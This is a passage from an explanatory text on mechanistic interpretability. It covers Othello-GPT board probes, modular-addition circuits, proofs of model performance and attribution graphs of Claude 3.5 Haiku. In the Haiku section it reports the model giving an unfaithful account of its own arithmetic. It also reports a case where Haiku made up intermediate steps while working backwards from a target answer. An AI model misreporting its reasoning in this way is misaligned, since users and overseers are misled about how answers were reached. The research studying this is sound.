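A probe can also find information that the network never uses, like age in the loan example, so Li and colleagues edited the activations to test whether Othello-GPT uses the board position. They gave it an unfinished game and chose one square to change, for example from white to black. They adjusted the activations at the latest move in small steps until the probe's output changed to the new colour. Because later layers also draw on activations from before the edit, the researchers repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards. In one illustrated case, the layer after the first edit restored the original colour, and the change held only after further edits.

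If the network uses the represented board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. When that board allowed N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its predictions from before the edit were scored against the edited boards. Each illegal move counts as two errors because it displaces a legal one, so 0.12 errors is equivalent to one wrong move in about 17 positions.

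They ran another 1,000 cases with edited boards that no legal game could produce. The network averaged 0.06 errors, against 2.59 without the edit. It could not have memorised suitable replies to these positions, so the result is strong evidence that its predictions depend on the represented board.

The same edits can be used to make heat maps. Li and colleagues changed each square of the network's represented board in turn and coloured it by how much the change lowered the probability of the network's chosen move. For the network trained on random games, the strongly coloured squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Unlike the chest X-ray overlays, these maps show the effect of changing a represented fact, and anyone who knows the rules of Othello can check them.

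### Mine and yours

Because the linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the failure to how the squares were labelled. They relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. On 1,000 games held out from training, a linear probe then got up to 99.6% of squares right (about one wrong square in every four boards), compared with about 75% for a linear probe using black and white.

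Both sets of labels describe the same board, but converting one into the other depends on whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. No weighted sum of "mine" and "black to move" can express that rule, because being "mine" counts towards black on one turn and against it on the next. A nonlinear probe can learn the conversion, which explains why it succeeded with the original labels. The new labels also suit the task better because one rule for finding legal moves then works for both players.

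They also help answer Garg's objection. Using a linear probe for "mine" and "yours", he closed 92% of the gap between the simple move summary's score and a perfect score. A linear probe can do little of the computation needed to track flips, so the network must have done most of it.

Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to edit the board. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. This method left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the original method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors.

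They call the original choice of labels "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are natural categories for someone looking at a board, but Othello-GPT never saw a board. A readout can therefore fail even when the information is there in a simple form, because the researcher chose the wrong categories. The risk is greater with a hospital classifier or a language model, where researchers have no rulebook to help them find better ones.

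### One board or many small rules

Researchers often say that Othello-GPT has a "world model", meaning an internal model of the process that produces its data. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that the network learned a hidden model of the rules and the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, made the same case for seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, fewer than 0.1% of each model's top choices were illegal, and the models' representations of the same games aligned closely. But the representations of networks that had learned the same collection of shortcuts might align too. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

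Other researchers see the network as a collection of local rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to describe each MLP unit with a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5. In a typical rule, one square is empty, the next along a diagonal is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine", which makes a move on the empty square legal.

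They tested such rules by silencing the units tied to one line of discs. The probability of a move outside the centre fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that line made the move legal, and in 0.76% of those where only a different line did. The tenfold difference supports the rules, but in most cases the move kept a fair share of its probability, so the network must have other ways of predicting it.

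The network can use these local rules and still represent the board, because the board supplies their inputs. An ordinary Othello program also checks one line at a time. The way the network computes the board is better evidence that it relies on a patchwork of rules. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier finding about a unit that roughly follows this rule: if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule ignores whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct the errors.

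The network can also find legal moves without using the full board position. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, it sometimes computed the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probe could read the whole board. This became more common towards the end of the game, when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors against 1.988 without the edit, so the representation is one cause of the predictions even when it is not the only one.

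In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave every position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a small sample. A network that learned in terms of the board would give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and would tend to distinguish lists that lead to different ones. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 for the first property and 0.624 for the second. One that started from random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843, so Othello training brought no advantage.

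Vafa and colleagues suggest one reason is that two different positions can allow the same legal moves, so a network trained only to predict moves has little need to distinguish them. When they trained networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained wrong squares but still implied the right legal moves. These experiments test what a network carries over to a new task, while the edits test how it predicts moves in the task it was trained on, so Othello-GPT can use an internal board to predict legal moves without having a general-purpose model of the game.

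Coherence also depends on the training data. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a network trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. The network trained on random games did not have this fault. Cao and colleagues found that it largely follows the rules, although the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. Their probes can also distinguish legal from illegal moves using its activations, but the paper leaves open whether the network uses that information.

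*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the edits show the network learned a representation of the board and uses it in prediction. It argues that calling this representation a "world model" gives no further reason to credit the network with understanding, contrary to what the computer scientist Andrew Ng had suggested.

### Legal moves and good moves

These experiments do not show that Othello-GPT plays well. The main version was trained on random legal moves, so if eight moves are legal, the ideal output gives each a probability of one eighth. A move that wins a corner, which the opponent can never flip back, should get the same probability as a blunder that gives the corner away. Researchers have also found recognisable concepts in the activations of the chess engine AlphaZero, but it was trained to win.

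The network trained on championship games learned from stronger play, and its heat maps highlight many squares that don't affect whether a move is legal. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of strategy, which is plausible, but their error rates measure only whether the network's moves were legal. Even a perfect readout of the board would not show whether a move was good. Testing that would require playing out the games and counting the wins.

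## A small network explained well enough to prove that it is right

Every sum has one right answer, whereas the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal but not which are good. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, then worked out from its weights how it did so. Adding modulo 113 means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17 instead of 130.

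The network takes three tokens, the two numbers and an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. It has a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and an MLP of 512 units. Each number is an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input shows that 50 is one more than 49. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right while still failing on the rest, which means it had only memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

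### Addition by rotation

The network turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, counting up by one means turning through k/113 of a full circle, an angle written as w below. This network uses five frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 14 each step is 44.6°, so after dropping full circles, 50 lies at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°. The calculation for a = 50 and b = 80 then has four steps:

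1. The embedding, which converts each token into its starting numbers in the residual stream, supplies the cosine and sine of each angle. They are 0.34 and 0.94 for 50, and 0.85 and −0.53 for 80.
2. The attention heads and MLP combine them into the cosine and sine of the total angle, 38.2°:
   - cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53 = 0.79
   - sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb) = 0.94 × 0.85 − 0.34 × 0.53 = 0.62
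3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc). This is only a weighted sum of the two results from step 2, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c.
4. The network adds up the results for all five frequencies to get the score for c.

When c is 17, a + b − c is 113, and 113 steps make a whole number of full circles at all five frequencies. The cosine of a full circle is 1, so 17 gets the highest value a cosine can have at each frequency.

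One frequency would hardly be enough to single out 17. At k = 14, the eight steps from 17 to 25 come to 356.8°, almost a full circle, so 25 scores 0.998, nearly the same as 17, but the other frequencies separate the two.

| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
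| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The wrong answers with the highest score are 33 and 1, which tie. The table rounds its figures and weights the five frequencies equally, whereas the trained network gives them weights from about 42 to 67.

### Removing the key frequencies, and removing everything else

Nanda and colleagues first noticed the frequencies when they applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the embedding. Only six frequencies had sizeable amplitudes, and five of those mattered later in the network. The MLP's activations also contained the predicted quantities. The formula in step 2 accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation along each of ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of the five key frequencies. The complete formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

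They then tested the account by intervening on the network and measuring the resulting loss, a penalty that approaches zero as the network becomes confident in the right answers. Giving all 113 possible answers equal probability produces a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 MLP units with formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
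| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing the key frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Few readouts of any network pass such a severe test. The results address the first three questions from the loan example by showing that the information is there, the answers depend on it, and very little of the computation is left unexplained.

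The explanation also allowed the researchers to detect progress that accuracy didn't show. At each stage of training, they measured the network's performance with only its key frequencies and with those frequencies removed. The network developed the rotation method between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. Accuracy improved suddenly afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised.

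### Two algorithms with the same accuracy

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks add this well by a different method. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had fixed so that it always drew equally on both numbers. Both reached 100% accuracy and arranged the numbers in circles.

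The standard transformer added angles as described above, a method Zhong and colleagues call Clock. The network with fixed attention instead took the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, a method they call Pizza. On a clock face, the pairs 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 7 and 11 all add up to 6 modulo 12, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 3 to 9, so the line identifies the sum. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ.

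The Pizza score for each candidate reflects this weakness:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the Clock score. The first factor shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, which makes the right answer harder to pick out. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

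Zhong and colleagues also used the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. In the network with fixed attention, the right answer's score depended strongly on the difference between the two inputs. When they isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. But neither algorithm is universal, since only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

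*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, despite their differences, Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method of identifying a number from its remainders. Whether two networks work "the same way" thus depends partly on how abstractly one describes them. The scores of Clock and Pizza networks still respond differently to particular inputs, so an engineer who wanted to know which sums were most at risk from a small disturbance would need the more detailed description.

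Even that account can be incomplete. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in a supposed Pizza network's total scores, while the Pizza formula explained 86%. The network's main frequencies followed the Pizza formula, but weaker signals at twice those frequencies compensated for that formula's weakness where the inputs were nearly opposite.

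### Turning a mechanism into a guarantee

Running all 12,769 sums through an addition network takes moments and proves how accurate it is, without any explanation of how it works. But the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, and most useful networks have far too many to check. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether understanding a network's mechanism could shorten the proof.

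Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all for comparison, and the networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. Each network has one attention head and no MLP. The head attends mostly to the larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. For the input 7, 20, 41, 40, the head therefore puts about 77% of its attention on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40, so the copied signal for 41 is the strongest and the network outputs 41.

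To get a guarantee, the researchers first prove that, for any possible weights, a certain calculation never returns a figure higher than the network's true accuracy. Then they run the calculation on the weights of a particular network. This way, a wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, only one too low to be useful.

One of their proofs considers only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. They showed that if a network is right on all the relevant inputs of this kind, it must also be right on mixtures of them, so the proof can cover 7, 20, 41, 40 by checking simpler inputs such as 7, 7, 41, 40 and 20, 20, 41, 40. Shorter proofs also group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them, which is reasonable because the head gives them so little attention.

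| Method | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers and assume the worst | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the operations further lowers the guarantee much more, and some of the 102 methods tested guaranteed almost nothing. The network's accuracy is the same as before, and the guarantee falls short of it because of whatever the shorter proof could not account for. A guarantee of 70.2% therefore does not mean that the network is wrong on three inputs in ten.

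This measures faithfulness as a number, as Jacovi and Goldberg had wanted. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that more closely followed the simple rule of giving more attention to bigger numbers.

### How small errors accumulate

When Nanda and colleagues deleted the parts of the addition network that their account did not explain, performance improved. This is good evidence that those parts were harmless on the inputs they tested. A proof must also cover untested inputs, so it has to assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would hurt performance most.

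These assumptions may weaken the guarantee only slightly for one component, but they compound. Gross and colleagues found that a simple pattern closely approximated the calculation that directs the attention head, which multiplies several matrices (tables of weights) together. When they approximated each matrix separately, every error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They could have shown that the errors mostly cancel by multiplying out the matrices in full, but a short proof is meant to avoid that work. They suspect that such cancellation often has no short explanation.

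Depth makes this worse. Suppose that each of ten layers introduces an error of 0.01 and could at worst triple any error it receives. The worst-case total is then about 295, even if the real errors never add up to more than 0.1.

### How far the proofs reach

Gross and colleagues left out MLPs, which contain much of a language model's computation. Yip and colleagues studied the MLP in the Pizza networks. Earlier researchers had described its inputs and outputs, but confirmed how they were related only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each unit. This let them prove, without running every input, that the approximation was off by at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3% to 5%, so the bound is correct but very loose.

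Proofs can also help choose between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways. Wu and colleagues proposed an account that drew on both explanations and turned it into a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks but gave no guarantee for roughly half, many of which turned out to depart from the proposed mechanism.

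A proof based on one of the earlier explanations could guarantee only 0% accuracy for each of the 100 networks. The explanation's proponents had supported it with interventions, but Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated those interventions on a network that they knew the explanation did not fit. So an intervention can come out as predicted even when the explanation is wrong. A failed proof doesn't refute an explanation either, because whoever translates the explanation into mathematics may do it too pessimistically. The earlier explanation had correctly described part of what the networks do.

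The largest attempt so far, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), uses a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The paper starts from a crosscoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of many layers in terms of one shared set of features. A single recipe could in principle turn any crosscoder into a proof, so nobody would have to write one by hand for each network. The recipe gave meaningful limits on the error within a single MLP layer, but none for the whole model.

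Other researchers prove narrower claims about circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits that are guaranteed to agree with the full network over a whole region of inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short program throughout a stated range of inputs, but does not claim to verify arbitrary language models end to end. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both proofs from mechanism and guaranteed circuits still work only on small models, because the techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers.

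The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has largely given up on proof for large networks. Its post *Formal verification heuristic explanations and surprise* calls provable guarantees for them "unworkable as a long-term goal". The Center pursues estimates instead, which need not assume the worst case for every unexplained error. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), the Center's researchers predicted a network's average output from its weights by tracking the averages, spreads and correlations of the activations through each layer. With four hidden layers of 256 units, this was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than running the network on random inputs.

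Those networks had random weights. Training creates structure that the method does not yet handle, and *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method must handle it to be useful in practice. That is still far off. The Alignment Research Center has a collection of tiny trained networks called *AlgZoo*, and for one with only 432 parameters, the Center would regard an estimate from the mechanism that matched random sampling as a major research breakthrough.

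### What "right" means in a proof

Besides size, specifying the task can be an obstacle. Every guarantee that Gross and colleagues prove is a minimum average score over a stated range of inputs, so someone must first specify the inputs and write down a rule for scoring each answer. For the task of finding the largest of four numbers, both fit on one line. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues name board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as other areas where such a specification is possible.

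No such rule exists for a chest X-ray. If anyone could write a formula that diagnosed pneumonia from the pixels, hospitals could use it instead of the network. Developers have only a set of labelled examples, and a proof that the network matches the labels would inherit any mistakes in them. The proof would also not cover X-rays outside the stated range of inputs, such as those from another hospital.

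A proof can still establish a narrower, exactly defined property. For example, the lender might want to prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. The attempt would fail for the loan network, but it would reveal a fault. With a postcode score of 0.9, raising income from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the score from −0.53 to −0.56, because unit 1 is still at zero while unit 2 has risen. The lender could correct the weights and prove that the fault was gone, but it would still not know whether the applicant with an income of 0.6 would have repaid the loan.

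## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and how it says it does

The small transformer only adds modulo 113, which helped Nanda and colleagues explain nearly all of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, uses one set of weights to add numbers, write rhymes and answer medical questions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of Haiku's computation for a simple sum, then asked Haiku how it had got the answer, and its explanation did not match what they had traced.

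### Splitting an activation into features

To trace a computation, researchers need parts they can name. The individual units of a language model, or neurons, looked like poor candidates. Nick Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two attempts to interpret them in 2023. Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a one-layer model out of 14, and the median score was 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

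The leading explanation was superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in representing many concepts. Suppose a layer has just two neurons and must represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

- French = (1, 0)
- Rhyme = (−0.5, 0.87)
- Texas = (−0.5, −0.87)

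A sentence about Texas might produce the activations (−1, −1.74), which is twice the Texas direction. A rhyme of the same strength would also put the first neuron at −1, so nobody could tell what that neuron represents from its activation alone.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such directions from a large number of recorded activations. It first computes a strength for every feature in its dictionary, most of them zero. Then it multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

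(error in the rebuilt activation)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The second term is needed because several recipes can produce the same activation. For example, (−1, −1.74) is also 3 × Texas + 1 × French + 1 × rhyme. That recipe has a total strength of 5, compared with 2 for Texas alone, so the penalty favours Texas alone. The number λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder trades for a shorter recipe. Real dictionaries hold up to millions of features, and nobody specifies in advance what any of them should mean.

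People name the features afterwards, by looking at the passages of text on which each feature is most active and the tokens it makes more likely. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in the companion methods paper *Circuit Tracing*, sometimes started from labels that a language model had written, but generally found human labels more reliable.

Ameisen and colleagues used arithmetic to check their feature labels. They ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the sums for which each feature was active. For this task, such a plot describes the feature completely. They found many mistakes in their labels. From ordinary text, they had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Under the wrong label, the feature would also be active for 37 + 58. They ask how much worse such errors must be among dozens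 of features for different shades of refusal, where no one can draw a complete plot.

### A replacement model and its arrows

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a model, but not how they lead to later activations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of the MLP blocks from that layer onwards. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 were active per token. The researchers call the model with these features in place of its MLP blocks a replacement model.

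The replacement model is an imperfect copy of Haiku, so they correct it for each prompt. They use Haiku's own attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on every other, and add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that one prompt.

With the attention patterns held fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens and the error terms. Each contribution is the source's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection, as in the loan network. In an attribution graph, features are points and contributions are arrows. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of points to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by about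 20%. The researchers then manually group features that play similar roles.

An arrow shows that one part of the replacement model fed another. To test whether Haiku works the same way, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed or added features in Haiku itself and measured what changed. They finalized their labels and groups before measuring these effects.

### Near 92 and ending in 5

For 36 + 59, the graph contains several paths that run side by side:

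1. A rough path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for "add something near 57" feeds one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds "the sum is near 92".
2. A precise path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed the "6 + 9" feature, which feeds "the sum ends in 5".
3. The paths meet in features for 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

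Another path works at a precision between these two.

The "6 + 9" feature works like one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs such entries because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step without also responding to pairs with a different sum. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If the weighted sums for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both pass it, then at least one of those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must pass it too, because they use the same four inputs and so have the same total. The model therefore first needs features for particular pairs of digits, and can then combine those that give the same answer.

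Suppressing the features for either last digit shut down the precise path but left the estimate mostly intact. Suppressing the rough features for either number did the reverse. Both paths therefore affect the answer, largely independently. With "ends in 6" suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself and kept the tens digit from the estimate. The same pattern would give 92 with "ends in 9" suppressed, since 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91. The labels are therefore better for predicting which part of the answer will change than what it will change to.

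The same "6 + 9" feature is also active in text that contains no arithmetic problem. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is better evidence for the label than another sum would be, because a citation contains no instruction to add.

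The same arithmetic can be described in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how language models represent numbers and found evidence of the Clock method, with separate calculations for different remainders. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features show essentially the same method at high and low precision.

### The reply about carrying the 1

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the sum in one word, then asked how it had got the answer. Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1" and added the tens. When they traced how Haiku produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same paths as before and nothing in the graph that corresponds to carrying.

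The reply is still a sound justification, because anyone who adds the columns as it describes can confirm that the answer is 95. Knowing the mechanism in the graph does not confirm the answer, because the mechanism gives 95 only if the estimate lands between 90 and 100. An estimate of 88 would have led to 85. The unfaithful account is therefore the better reason for accepting the answer, though it would not help an engineer predict when Haiku will add wrongly.

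Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learning to add by a separate process that shaped its weights to produce right answers. The consequences could be more serious in another of their cases. Haiku had a target answer for a problem and wrote out steps towards it, but the graph showed it working backwards from the target and making up an intermediate figure that would lead there. A user who read those steps would take them for a calculation.

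### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The second example tests whether Haiku takes an intermediate step that does not appear in its output. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continues with "Austin". It might identify the state and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

In the graph, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "say Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku give words that were not capitals. The output therefore depends on separate groups of features for the place and the kind of answer required.

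The researchers then collected the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed "Texas" and added "California" in the Dallas prompt, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This shows that Haiku can look up a capital from whatever state those features represent, since the swap produced the matching capital and not just a wrong answer. A memorised sentence about Dallas could not explain this change. When the researchers substituted places that were not US states, they sometimes had to add the features more strongly, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

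The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route through Texas, and the swap does not rule it out. The swap also does not show that Austin is the right answer. If the model had learned in training that Houston was the capital, the same features could have passed "Texas" along the same path to the wrong city.

*ADAG* (2026), which describes a system for labelling such graphs automatically, reports that Arora and colleagues found circuitry very similar to Haiku's two-step route in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model.

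### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these describe simplified versions of the graphs and capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some failures occur because the graphs copy the model's attention patterns instead of explaining them. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, Haiku correctly picks B, 1945. The graph traces the letter back to a feature that marks the text after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method for explaining attention patterns through features and adding those explanations to the graphs.

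Other failures come from the features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. The transcoder had split "say 'during'" into narrower features for different contexts, and larger transcoders split such features further. Grouping these narrower features by hand makes the graph readable, but the researcher has to judge which ones belong together.

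A more general objection is that the replacement model may compute the same output in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their largest transcoders imitated two models.

| | Small 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Without the error terms, the small model's replacement chose the same next token as the original only 50% of the time on prompts selected to exclude easy tokens. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match on any given prompt, but the terms cannot be interpreted. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every point on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused.

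A replacement model can match the original model's output exactly without matching its mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers. Even so, the influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

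The interventions are also a coarse check, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features, tried several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. Since their procedure guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, they give most weight to changes in the model's final output, such as the switch to Sacramento, which are not guaranteed.

They conclude that finding nothing dangerous in a search of the graphs would be only weak evidence that a model was safe, since the method could easily have missed the problem.

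### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested so many places that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from that experiment and argues that methods for reading neural networks produce similar false findings. It cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that sparse autoencoders extract apparently interpretable features from transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. The features are presumably interpretable because of structure in the text, since even random weights turn similar words into similar activations. Convincing feature labels are therefore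 poor evidence that a model learned those concepts in training.

Others had used comparisons with random weights to check heat maps. The paper proposes making this comparison a statistical test for interpretability methods in general. Researchers would count only what they find in the trained network beyond what they find in a random one. To answer more specific questions, they would use copies with only some layers randomized, or copies saved partway through training. When the paper applied such a test to probes, some findings disappeared and others shrank substantially.

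The Dallas result is not a dead salmon in this sense, because a random network doesn't answer "Austin", and exchanging its features wouldn't reliably change its output to the capital of another state. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raises another objection that does apply. Large networks often contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so different and incompatible explanations can all pass a causal test. Removing one mechanism may also leave the behaviour unchanged because another takes over. Haiku's shortcut from Dallas to Austin suggests that this problem could arise here. The suggested remedy is to run more interventions and target them better.

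In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Probes built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes on the raw activations, particularly with prompts unlike those used in training. The team then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Lindsey and colleagues have a partial reply to this kind of result. They accept that a linear probe may be enough to test a hypothesis a researcher already has, but think that finding the right hypothesis is often harder. Researchers know to look for harmful intent, so they can train a probe for it, but few would have thought to train one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" and try it on journal citations.

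### Whether ordinary neurons were readable all along

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers never needed to untangle the neurons. He helped find some of the best-known evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, including a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now says that nothing in the network recovers the car from that combination, although the usual interpretation was that later neurons would.

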